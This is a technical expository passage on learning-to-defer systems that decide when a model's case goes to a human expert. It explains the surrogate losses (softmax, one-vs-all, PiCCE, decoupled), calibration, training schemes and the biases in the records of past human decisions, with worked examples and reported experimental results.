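On a yes-or-no question, a rejector that could detect with certainty that the model was wrong could also infer the right answer and skip the human. It can't do this if it has only accuracy rates, such as 60% for the model and 80% for the human.

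If the human uses only the inputs available to the model, a better model could in principle do what she does, but an organisation with little data or computing power may be unable to build one. Alur and colleagues therefore define their indistinguishable groups relative to the models that are feasible for the task. Under this definition, an expert can add value either by having information beyond those inputs or by using the same inputs better.

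If her advantage comes from private information that the rejector never receives, the rejector cannot incorporate it, and the paradox does not arise. Private information can make her hard to replace without preventing perfect routing. For example, in the variant where she is right 95% or 80% of the time and the model 75%, the best visible rule routes every case correctly. The rejector needs only a visible sign that private information is likely to help, such as a record showing that this doctor has treated the patient for years.

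### Combining the two answers

Deferral normally adopts the human's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proposes learning to correct that answer instead, and other systems combine answers from the human and the model on every case. The human's answer then gives the system some of her private information. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining answers is the more natural choice when the human and the model have very different information.

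How much the human's extra knowledge helps depends on what she passes on. In the hidden-fact example, suppose the model answers yes with a probability of 75%, and the human is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. The probability of yes rises to 87.5% if she says yes and falls to about 56% if she says no. Yes remains more likely in both cases, so the combined system always gives the model's answer and stays at 75% accuracy. If she also reports whether the hidden fact is present, the system can follow her when it is and the model when it is not, which raises accuracy to 85%.

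This is true of yes-or-no questions in general. For a given visible input, a combining rule can keep the model's answer, follow the human's, or reverse one of them. If both parties are right more than half the time, reversing does not help, so combining the answers alone cannot be more accurate than the best visible rule. With three or more possible answers, a combining rule has more options. For example, it could follow a doctor when she names a rare disease and otherwise use the model's diagnosis.

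The human's bare answer does improve the probabilities. In the example, it lowers the mean squared error from 0.1875 to about 0.164. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They sort inputs into groups within which no feasible model has significant predictive power, then predict the outcome in each group from the human's answer alone. Apart from a small approximation term, the squared error in each group is lower than any feasible model's by at least:

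4 × (covariance of the human's answer with the outcome)²

The covariance in the example is 0.075, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.0225. The actual improvement is 0.0234, although no decision changes.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) use this difference to criticize expertise audits in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They prove that the value of consulting the human equals the expected gain from abandoning the model's choice after learning her answer. Information that never changes the choice therefore has no value for the decision, however much it improves the probability estimates.

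In a test of the idea, five radiologists read 500 chest X-rays, each looking for five conditions, which makes 25 pairs of reader and condition. When both kinds of error were equally bad, the images on which a reader added the most information also tended to be those where consulting the reader improved the expected reward most, with an average correlation of 0.48. When the rewards were changed so that the system should report a condition only if its probability was above five-sixths, the reader's opinion no longer changed the best action on any image in 18 of the 25 pairs, although the readings were the same.

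The difference affects which images the reader should review. With errors penalized equally and time to review 10% of the images, choosing images by the estimated value of the reader's opinion raised the reward per image by 0.088, compared with 0.046 when choosing by how much information the reader was likely to add.

### What combining does to calibration

Delegation passes on one party's answer, so it keeps that party's calibration. Nalisnick and colleagues found that two common ways of combining answers lose the human's calibration.

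One method trains a second model on the first model's probabilities and the human's answer. The human may give the same answer whether she is 60% or 95% sure, and the second model cannot recover the difference. In a simulation, the chance of a yes depended on two variables with four levels each, one available to the model and the other to the human. The combined probabilities were perfectly calibrated at each level of the model's variable. At the levels of the human's variable, they differed from the true rates by an average of 0.090 when the two variables overlapped and 0.144 when they were independent.

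The other method uses Bayes' rule. For each possible answer, it multiplies the model's probability by how often the human gives the response she gave when that answer is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. This method also assumes independent errors, so if the human and the model work from the same image, the combined probabilities are wrong even when the model's own are perfect.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this prediction on ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted images and human judgements that Steyvers and colleagues used. They drew one human answer per image and combined it with the output of a neural network. They made the network more or less confident without changing its answers, so only its calibration varied. The best-calibrated network never produced the best combination, whether they measured accuracy, calibration or the quality of the probabilities.

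A second experiment used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The model received only the images. The simulated humans were four trained classifiers with access to different information. When the simulated human had only the patient data, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination on all three measures. When the simulated human was a copy of the image model, the worst-calibrated model gave the most accurate combination. When the simulated human had both the image and the patient data, the third-best-calibrated model worked best.

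The pattern held in all but one of 56 checks in which the researchers added random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis to the simulated humans' answers. It supports the theory about shared and separate information, but no doctor took part in the skin-lesion experiment. A combined system can also be more accurate than the human or the model alone even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

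### Fitting the model's confidence to the human's

In many workplaces, the human decides after seeing the model's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show how private information can make even perfectly calibrated confidence misleading in this arrangement. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to say yes as her own or the model's confidence in yes rises. In the following example, a doctor decides whether to treat, and the four combinations are equally common.

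| Doctor's confidence that the patient is ill | Actually ill when the model gives 40% | Actually ill when the model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 90% |

The model is calibrated, since the two columns average 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since 45% of patients are ill when it is low and 55% when it is high. The best policy treats the patients in the top-left and bottom-right cells and is right 75% of the time. But it requires a doctor with low confidence to treat when the model gives 40% but not when it gives 60%. A doctor who is rational in the sense above can do no better than treating only the patients in the bottom-right cell, a policy that is right 70% of the time.

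Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that this can happen even if the model's figure is the true probability given everything the model receives. The figure averages over what the doctor knows, so the true probability for cases with the same figure can change with her confidence. They call the model's confidence *human-aligned* if the true probability of yes never falls when both parties' confidence stays the same or rises. Some rational policy is the best possible one if alignment is perfect, and otherwise the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation.

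One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the human's confidence. In the example, when the model's original figure is 40%, a doubtful doctor would see 60% and a confident one would see 20%. When it is 60%, the doubtful doctor would see 30% and the confident one would see 90%. Treating whenever the new figure is above 50% then gives the full 75%. But the system has to know the doctor's confidence first, so she has to look at every case, and deferral is meant to save her that work.

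One analysis used data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photos of cities and census records with a model's advice. The model's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with people's own confidence only in the city task, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the model alone. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot establish that alignment was the cause.

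Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could change the guess after seeing an AI's probability. The AI was equally well calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Participants whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

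A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group but used a recalibrated AI. Recalibration reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. The share of best final guesses rose by only about two percentage points, and the evidence for that gain was strong only where the first guess was already the best one.

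## Why do trained deferral rules misjudge the human's competence?

Misrouting can happen even when the human has no private information. In region C of the earlier example, a rejector could learn to defer from the inputs alone. Training often fails to produce that rejector, partly because it cannot minimize the system's error rate directly. It minimizes a surrogate loss instead, which can distort the estimate of the human's competence or weaken the model.

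### Why training needs a substitute

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, each in a direction that lowers some loss. The number of errors the system makes doesn't provide such a direction, because almost every small adjustment leaves all the decisions unchanged, and the number changes abruptly only when a decision flips.

Other efficient search methods can also fail to find a good classifier and rejector. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies yes-or-no questions where the classifier and the rejector each divide the data with one straight boundary. It proves that, even when some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that beats the 50% error rate of a coin toss by any fixed amount, however small. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer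 scientists believe. Without the human, linear programming quickly finds a perfect boundary whenever one exists. The paper also gives an exact method for the version with a human, but it works only on moderately sized problems.

Most methods therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead.

### The softmax loss and its minimum

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. If a question has K possible answers, the network has K + 1 outputs, one for each answer and one for "defer". A *softmax* function makes the outputs positive and scales them to add up to 1. The system gives the answer with the largest output, or defers if the "defer" output is the largest.

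Write s(k) for the output for answer k. On a training case whose true answer is y, the loss is:

loss = −log s(y) − [human right] × log s(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term falls as the output for the true answer rises. The second term falls as the "defer" output rises, but it counts only when the human was right.

To find the minimum, take all the cases with the same input x. Let p(k) be the share of them whose true answer is k, and let q be the share the human gets right. Their average loss is:

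−p(1) log s(1) − … − p(K) log s(K) − q log s(defer)

Because the outputs add up to 1, raising one means lowering another. A small rise in an output lowers the loss at a rate equal to its weight, p(k) or q, divided by its current value. At the minimum all these rates are equal, since otherwise moving a little from one output to another would lower the loss further. The outputs are therefore proportional to the weights. The weights p(k) add up to 1 and q comes on top, so the total is 1 + q, and:

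s(k) = p(k) / (1 + q)  and  s(defer) = q / (1 + q)

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" is largest exactly when q is larger than every p(k), which is the optimal rule. In region C, the human is right 80% of the time. If "yes" is the true answer in 60% of the region's cases, the outputs are 0.33 for "yes", 0.22 for "no" and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers.

Rearranging the last formula gives the human's accuracy:

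q = s(defer) / (1 − s(defer))

An output of 1/2 corresponds to a human who is always right, so no higher output corresponds to a possible accuracy. But a softmax output can be anything up to 1, and an output of 0.6 would mean that the human is right 150% of the time.

### Where the wrong value does harm

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network to either classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, or defer to a simulated human. The human was right 75% of the time on five kinds and 20% on the others. On 39.4% of the test images, the network's "defer" output implied that the human's accuracy was above 100%.

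Capping these estimates at 100% makes them valid probabilities, but they are still far too high for a human who is never more than 75% accurate. After capping, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 7.58 percentage points. Using the "defer" output as the estimate gave errors of 37 to 39 points in tests with a competent simulated human.

The conversion also magnifies small errors near the top of the valid range. An output of 0.45 converts to an accuracy of 82%, 0.50 to 100%, and 0.55 to 122%.

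A simple choice about whether to defer can still be right despite these errors, because it depends only on which output is largest. Other uses require the estimate of the human's accuracy to be right. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time, the model is right 78% of the time, and each deferral carries a penalty equal to 0.05 of an error. The model should answer, because the human's two-point advantage is smaller than the five-point penalty. A rejector that estimates the human's accuracy at 90% will defer instead, even though it correctly ranks the human above the model. Choosing between experts who charge different fees also requires accurate estimates, as does telling a doctor how likely the deferred decision is to be wrong.

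*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) showed that when there are several experts, an error in one expert's estimated accuracy can distort the estimates for the others. With the paper's version of the softmax loss, the model has one output for each expert, and an expert's estimated accuracy is that output divided by one minus the sum of all the experts' outputs. If two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time, their outputs should be 0.33 and 0.25. If training raises the first output to 0.43 and lowers the class outputs by the same total, the second expert's estimated accuracy rises from 60% to 78%, even though that expert's output is still correct.

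### Two repairs

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, a design called *one-vs-all*. Each possible answer has a classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and one more classifier estimates the probability that the human will be right. If this last classifier outputs u, its part of the loss is −log u when the human is right and −log(1 − u) when the human is wrong. The average of this loss is lowest when u equals q, the true probability that the human is right, so u estimates the human's accuracy directly. It also always lies between 0 and 1.

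On the CIFAR-10 task, this change cut the calibration error from 7.58 to 3.01 points. It also made estimates much more accurate on skin-lesion images, where the simulated human was a network that also received patient data. The system's accuracy was comparable to or better than the softmax system's. The drawback is that the outputs for the possible answers no longer have to add up to 1, so they are not a proper set of probabilities.

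Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) replied in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that softmax did not cause the impossible estimates. They proved that such estimates arise from any loss of this general form that treats "defer" as interchangeable with the ordinary answers. Only one answer can be correct, so the answers' probabilities must add up to 1, whereas the human's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. On this account, the one-vs-all loss works because it handles deferral differently from the answers.

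Their own loss keeps an ordinary softmax for the answers. Let L be the exponential of the highest answer score, R the sum of the exponentials of the other answer scores, and D the exponential of the "defer" score. Then:

model's confidence = L / (L + R)

estimate of the human's accuracy = D / (D + R)

Both values lie between 0 and 1, and the second is larger exactly when D is larger than L, so the system can still defer by picking the highest score.

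In one test on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10, a simulated human was right 75% of the time on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest.

| Loss | System error | Cases deferred | Calibration error for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 24.1% | 39.8% | 18.7 points |
| One-vs-all | 22.8% | 20.2% | 6.1 points |
| Modified softmax | 22.5% | 7.4% | 5.6 points |

The original loss deferred more than five times as many cases as the modified one and still made more errors. So although the original loss ranks the human and the model correctly at its minimum, a network trained with it on finite data can overestimate the human's accuracy enough to defer when it should not. With a simulated human who was 94% accurate on the 60 classes, the two softmax losses had similar error rates (18.7% for the original and 19.3% for the modified version), but the original deferred 60%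 of cases and the modified version 15%.

The improvement also appeared on ImageNet-16H, the set of distorted images with human judgements described earlier. The calibration error was 22.9 points with the original softmax, 11.6 with one-vs-all and 8.1 with the modified softmax.

### How the deferral term weakens the model

The competence gap also depends on the model, and training for deferral can make the model *underfit*, meaning that it performs poorly even on its training data. The rejector may then correctly defer many cases that a properly trained model would have handled better than the human.

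*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) traces one cause to the cost of human time. The softmax loss weights each action by the highest possible cost minus that action's cost. If only errors count, a wrong answer has the highest cost, 1, so its weight is 0. Adding a fixed charge c for consulting the human raises the highest cost to 1 + c, the cost of deferring to a human who is wrong. Every wrong answer then has weight c, so training slightly raises the model's output for it.

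If the human is always wrong on some input, the output for answer k at the minimum is:

s(k) = (p(k) + c) / (1 + Kc)

With 100 possible answers and an input whose true answer is certain, the output without a charge would be 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. A charge of 0.1 changes these outputs to 0.10 for the true answer and 0.009 for each wrong one. The true answer still has the largest output, but with limited data the network can easily confuse it with another. In tests on CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy on its own training images fell substantially as the charge rose. The one-vs-all loss also underfitted when it was extended to include a charge.

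Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two repairs, both of which leave the charge out while the classifier is learning:

- **Correcting the threshold.** The system learns the model's confidence and the human's error rate without the charge, then defers when the model's chance of error is at least the human's plus c. One trained network serves for every value of c, but the rule needs accurate values for both probabilities. They therefore used a softmax for the answers and a one-vs-all output for the human.
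- **Retraining the rejector.** The system freezes the classifier after the first round of training and learns only a new "defer" output, this time including the charge. The charge can then affect who answers a case without affecting the model's own answers.

### More experts, more errors

For several years, the usual view was that underfitting needed a consultation charge. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, showed that with several experts it occurs without one. The softmax loss adds a term for every expert who gets a case right, so the outputs for the ordinary answers become:

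s(k) = p(k) / (1 + sum of the experts' accuracies)

With one expert, the denominator is at most 2. With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, it is 17, and an answer with a 90% chance of being true gets an output of about 0.05. The differences between the answers' outputs shrink in the same proportion. Adding an expert can make a trained system worse, even though it can never make the best possible system worse, since that system can ignore the new expert.

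Their remedy is PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert". On each training case, it adds a term only for the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. The sum in the denominator then becomes the probability that at least one expert is right, which is never more than 1. They tested it on ImageNet photographs with simulated specialists in different dog breeds.

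| Loss | System error with 4 experts | System error with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.7% | 48.0% |
| Softmax with PiCCE | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| One-vs-all | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| One-vs-all with PiCCE | 42.4% | 42.3% |

The one-vs-all loss deteriorated most, even though its outputs have no shared denominator to dilute them. Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to the growing number of expert terms, but the formula above explains only the softmax failure.

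The same pattern appeared with real experts. On MiceBone, an image dataset that includes human experts' answers, going from two experts to eight raised the softmax system's error from 15.2% to 16.7%. With PiCCE, the same increase in experts lowered the error from 15.2% to 13.4%.

According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, PiCCE can underrate an expert who is right. When a generalist and a specialist are both right on a case and the generalist has the higher score, training with the softmax version lowers the specialist's score as it would the score of a wrong answer. The generalist is then more likely to be picked, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a simulation built to test this, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on the cases that both experts got right.

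The same paper proposes a *decoupled* loss, with a softmax for the possible answers and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. Each expert's output then depends only on that expert's record, and adding experts does not dilute the outputs for the answers. The researchers compared this loss with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using simulated experts whose skills overlapped heavily.

| Loss | System accuracy with 8 experts | System accuracy with 32 experts |
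|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Model trained alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Modified softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Softmax with PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Original softmax | 81.5% | 71.2% |

Every loss in the table except the decoupled one produced a system less accurate than the model on its own. The modified softmax works well with one expert but got worse with more, because its estimates of the experts share scores with the classifier. Its classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 68% as the pool grew from 8 experts to 32.

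The differences were much smaller with human answers. On CIFAR-10H, which adds many people's labels to CIFAR-10 images, the decoupled loss reached 96.2% with 20 human answers per image, and the five losses described above that allow deferral were all within a point of each other. The researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only a final layer, which left less room for underfitting. Each "expert" was also a numbered slot that different people filled on different images, so the result does not show how well any of the losses learns one person's strengths.

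### Training the model and the rejector together or apart

The simplest way to build a deferral system is in stages. The designers train a model for overall accuracy, train a second model to predict the human's errors, and defer whenever the human's predicted error is lower than the first model's. Punzi and colleagues call this staged learning, as opposed to joint learning, where one loss trains the classifier and the rejector together.

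Mozannar and Sontag use an example with two groups of cases to show what staged learning can miss. The human classifies the larger group perfectly, using a complicated boundary or private information. A straight line separates the classes in the smaller group, and the model can only draw straight lines. A model trained on all the cases draws a line that suits neither group. The best system gives the larger group to the human and has the model use the line that separates the smaller one.

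Suppose the larger group is 60% of cases and the compromise line is right 75% of the time on the smaller group. Even with perfect routing, the staged system scores 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 75 = 90%. If a line drawn for the smaller group alone is right 95% of the time, the joint system scores 98%. The staged system scores lower even though its rejector estimates the human's competence correctly, because the model uses some of its limited capacity to fit cases it will never decide.

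In 200 simulated versions of this problem, joint training beat staged training by an average of 6.39 percentage points, but only after Mozannar and Sontag changed the loss so that the classifier ignored every case the human got right. With the original loss, joint training did no better than staged training because the classifier was still being fitted to all cases. However, only the original loss has been proven to give the optimal rule when minimized.

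The advantage of joint training should shrink as models become more flexible. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. If the classifier's VC dimension is d, staged training has an error rate at least 1/(d + 1) higher than joint training on at least one problem. For straight boundaries in ten dimensions, d is 11, so the worst-case gap is at least 8 percentage points. For well-chosen model classes, the gap is at most e/d, where e is the rejector's VC dimension, so it is small when the classifier is much more flexible than the rejector.

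Staged learning can also use more of the data, because its classifier can learn from cases that no human expert has answered, while plain joint training needs the human's answer on every case. Charusaie and colleagues proved that this can give staged learning a better error guarantee when human answers are scarce and the best possible classifier is attainable.

In Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments, joint training outperformed staged training even with little data. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all with a simulated human's answers, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for staged training, which had to fit two networks instead of one. In another test, only 5,000 of 55,000 images had human answers. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the human's errors on the rest, then trained jointly on all the images. This reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with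 95.1% for the staged system.

The gap is much smaller with the decoupled loss. If the classifier and the rejector are separate networks, the loss splits into two parts that share no parameters, so training them together or in turn solves the same problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* reports that the two methods differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Sharing a network between the two parts added about 0.4 points.

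But a classifier trained separately under this loss does not account for where the human is good. In the two-group example, it would learn the same compromise line as staged learning. The decoupled loss protects the model from underfitting, but it loses the specialisation that joint training was meant to achieve. This is worthwhile only if the model is flexible enough to do well on all the cases.

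### What a consistency guarantee covers

Papers on these losses usually prove *Bayes-consistency*, which means that as the average surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all possible functions, the system's error approaches that of the best rule based on the visible inputs. The original softmax, one-vs-all and modified softmax losses all have this property. However, the property doesn't determine how a network will behave after training on a few thousand cases, and its proof assumes that the network can represent any rule. Narasimhan and colleagues could therefore find severe underfitting in losses that had been correctly proved consistent.

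A second property, *realizable H-consistency*, concerns a limited class of models, H. A loss has this property if minimizing it yields a perfect classifier and rejector whenever H contains such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the earlier softmax and one-vs-all losses lack this property and failed in a simulation where a perfect pair of straight boundaries existed. They proposed a loss that has it, but left open whether that loss was also Bayes-consistent.

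Realizable H-consistency and Bayes consistency do not imply each other. A loss modelled on the one Madras and colleagues used has only the first. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, making the classifier appear better everywhere.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that their 2024 work settled the open question with a family of single-expert losses that have both properties. They then extended the approach to several experts. For one of the new losses, they also proved an *H-consistency bound*. This bound holds at any stage of training and limits how far the system's error can be from the best in the class, given how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum.

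These results describe the minimum of a loss and do not guarantee that training will reach it. An algorithm that could always quickly minimize a realizable H-consistent loss would also solve the straight-boundary problem that Mozannar and colleagues proved hard.

The loss with the 2025 bound proved difficult to train. For each case, it equals 1 minus the sum of the network's outputs for the true answer and for the experts who were right. The loss depends only on this sum, so the network can lower it by relying on an expert and never learning to classify. The corrections also become very weak when the sum is close to zero, which is when the network's outputs most need correcting. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* reports a classifier accuracy of about 10% under this loss in the CIFAR-10 test with simulated experts, no better than guessing among ten classes.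 On a dataset of forest types, the system deferred every case.

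## What can records of past human decisions fail to show?

A rejector estimates the human's competence from past cases, so even a perfect training objective cannot make up for what those cases leave out. The useful cases record the human's answer, the model's answer and the correct answer. Most organisations have few of these, and they often come from an unusual part of the work. The human's competence may also have changed since the cases were recorded.

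### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the human is 5 points more accurate than the model in one region, and exactly one of them is right on 25% of cases there. Then only the human is right on 15% of cases, and only the model on 10%. On the other 75%, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't help determine which is more accurate.

Write d for the share of cases where exactly one party is right, and g for the gap. The number of cases that a standard paired test needs to detect the gap is about:

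n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which allows a false alarm one time in twenty when the parties are equally good. The 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.25 and g = 0.05, n is about 780. On average, the human alone is right on 117 of those cases and the model alone on 78.

| True gap | Cases needed when exactly one party is right on 25% |
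|---|---|
| 20 points | 47 |
| 10 points | 190 |
| 5 points | 780 |
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 19,600 |

These figures are for one region. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) cites 50 cases a day as an average workload for a radiologist. At that rate, a radiologist would need about 16 working days to read the cases for one region with a five-point gap, and 156 for ten such regions.

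A rejector can route sensibly on less evidence than it would need to prove which party is better. If it has 100 cases from this region and chooses whichever party did better on them, it picks the worse party about 16% of the time, for an average loss of 0.8 points. With ten cases, the error rate rises to more than a third. Nalisnick and colleagues' theorem requires groups fine enough to separate the human's strengths from the model's, but finer groups contain fewer records each.

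### Filling in missing human answers

Standard methods for learning to defer need the human's answer on every training case. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, say this is far from ordinary practice. In online fraud detection, analysts might review only 5% of purchases. If every analyst in a team of ten had to review every deferred purchase, the team could handle only a tenth as many. Researchers often simulate the humans instead. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for testing deferral methods, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts.

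Another option is to predict the expert's missing answers from a few real ones. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) first train a network on the true answers, which gives each case a compact set of features. A second model learns from those features where the expert is right, using the cases she has answered and patterns in the rest. For each unanswered case, the method then fills in the true answer if the second model predicts that she would be right, and a random wrong answer otherwise.

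In a test on chest X-rays read by real radiologists, every deferral algorithm beat both the model and the radiologist with only six expert answers per class. Average accuracy was 98.96% of what they achieved with a full set of answers. If the full set gave 90% accuracy, six answers per class would give about 89%, a small loss that could still cancel a small gain from routing.

Extra answers brought diminishing returns. For one simulated expert on CIFAR-100, predictions of when the expert would be right scored 79.7 out of 100 with 40 answers and 87.0 with 5,000. The method assumes that an expert's strengths depend on the same features that help to identify the right answer. If an expert does badly on images from one make of scanner, and the make has nothing to do with the diagnosis, the features may not include the scanner's make.

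Nguyen and colleagues use *expectation-maximisation* to fill in missing answers during training rather than in advance. The method uses its current models of the experts to estimate those answers and who should take each case, retrains the models on the completed data, and repeats both steps. To test it, they randomly deleted answers and measured accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between model and humans.

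| Data and humans | No answers missing | 30% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 75.4 | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue), two real experts | 89.5 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone (microscope images), eight real experts | 79.6 | 83.5 | 83.1 |

With simulated experts, accuracy fell when there were fewer answers, as expected. But with the eight real experts on MiceBone, deleting answers improved the system. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. A simple deferral system would favour the expert who looked best in its training data, and this was a different expert when the system was trained on 30% of the answers instead of all of them. The expert who looked best in the full set of answers was not the best choice for the test images.

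### Experts with no record at all

When a hospital hires a radiologist or borrows one from a neighbouring hospital, a rejector trained on her colleagues' decisions has no record of hers. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a rejector that takes two inputs, the case and a small set of the current expert's past answers. Its training covers many experts, each with such a set, so that it learns to estimate an expert's competence from a few answers. One version gives more weight to past answers on cases similar to the new one.

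The simple alternative is to treat every expert as average. Suppose the model is right on 85% of one type of case, while half the experts are right on 95% and the other half on 65%. The average expert is right on 80%, so a rejector that uses the average never defers these cases and scores 85%. A rejector that could recognise the stronger half, and defer only to them, would score 90%.

A small set of examples is, by itself, weak evidence of an expert's accuracy. An expert who gets 16 of 20 cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%. The method can do better than this because it also uses what it has learned about other experts, but it assumes that the new expert comes from the same population. Tailor and colleagues justify this by noting that radiologists at one hospital have presumably had similar training and certification. The assumption is weaker for someone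 trained in another country or, to use one of their own examples, a familiar radiologist whose mental abilities have begun to decline.

### Records that cover only the hard cases

Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random, but answers in real records are not missing at random. Many organisations already send humans the cases where the model is least confident, so their records contain human answers for those cases and almost none for the rest.

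In the three-region example, a system that defers only cases in region C collects evidence that the human is right 80% of the time there. It collects no evidence about her accuracy in A, where she is right 90% of the time, or in B. A rejector that applied the figure from C everywhere would underestimate her accuracy in A by ten percentage points, and more cases from C would not correct the error.

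Mozannar and Sontag address missing human answers by predicting the human's errors from the cases the human did answer. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the answered and unanswered cases differ systematically. They conclude that learning to defer cannot improve an existing deferral system and cannot be updated from the data it produces. That is true when a strict threshold decides every case. If the organisation also sends humans a small random sample of the cases the model would normally keep, the record includes human decisions across the whole range, though only a few for those cases.

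### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Even when a human decision is on record, the correct answer may stay unknown, a problem called *selective labels*. A shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent, and a court that refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have been arrested again.

Suppose two fraud analysts each review 1,000 similar purchases, of which 100 are fraudulent.

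| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases declined | 100 (70 fraudulent) | 400 (90 fraudulent) |
| Purchases approved | 900 (30 fraudulent) | 600 (10 fraudulent) |
| Accuracy on approved purchases, where the truth is known | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on all purchases | 94% | 68% |

The known outcomes make the second analyst look better, although she turned away 310 honest customers. A rejector trained on those outcomes would send her more work. Leitão and colleagues describe a partial solution from earlier research, which is to compare how many cases each decision-maker declines and how many bad cases each lets through, since both remain visible. The second analyst let through 20 fewer frauds than the first but declined 300 more purchases. This doesn't settle who is better, but it shows that accuracy on approved purchases was misleading.

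Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, train a model and a rejector from records that contain only what people did and how it turned out. In one of their examples, a lender records the profit from the interest rate it offered each customer, but not what another rate would have earned.

The method starts from a standard correction called *inverse propensity weighting*. If a lender offered a high rate to 20 of 100 similar customers, each of those 20 outcomes counts five times, to stand in for the whole group. The correction accounts only for recorded differences between customers. It also fails if the lender never offered that group the high rate, because there are no outcomes to reweight.

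For such gaps, Gao and colleagues propose a variant that treats consistent human choices as a sign of expertise and uses them. This is reasonable where experienced people agree because they know what works. But it would also preserve a prejudice that everyone in the office shares, and the records could not reveal that prejudice because nobody tried the alternative. Gao and colleagues tested their methods on real and synthetic human decisions and report higher rewards than either humans or the algorithm achieved alone.

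### When other humans supply the true answer

In medical datasets, the "true" answer is often the opinion of a panel. A group of radiologists agreed on the labels for the chest X-rays in Hemmer and colleagues' study. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets that take the annotators' majority vote as the truth. In one of them, MiceBone, only 8 of the 79 annotators labelled every image, and the truth is the majority vote of those eight.

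Scoring people against a majority vote that includes their own overstates their accuracy. Suppose three doctors and a model are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and all their errors are independent. A doctor disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues give the opposite answer, which happens in 16% of cases, so each doctor appears to be 84% accurate. The majority itself is right in 89.6% of cases. The model, which has no vote, agrees with it in 0.8 × 89.6 + 0.2 × 10.4 = 73.8% of cases. The doctors therefore appear about ten points more accurate than an equally good model, and a rejector trained on these labels would defer to them too often.

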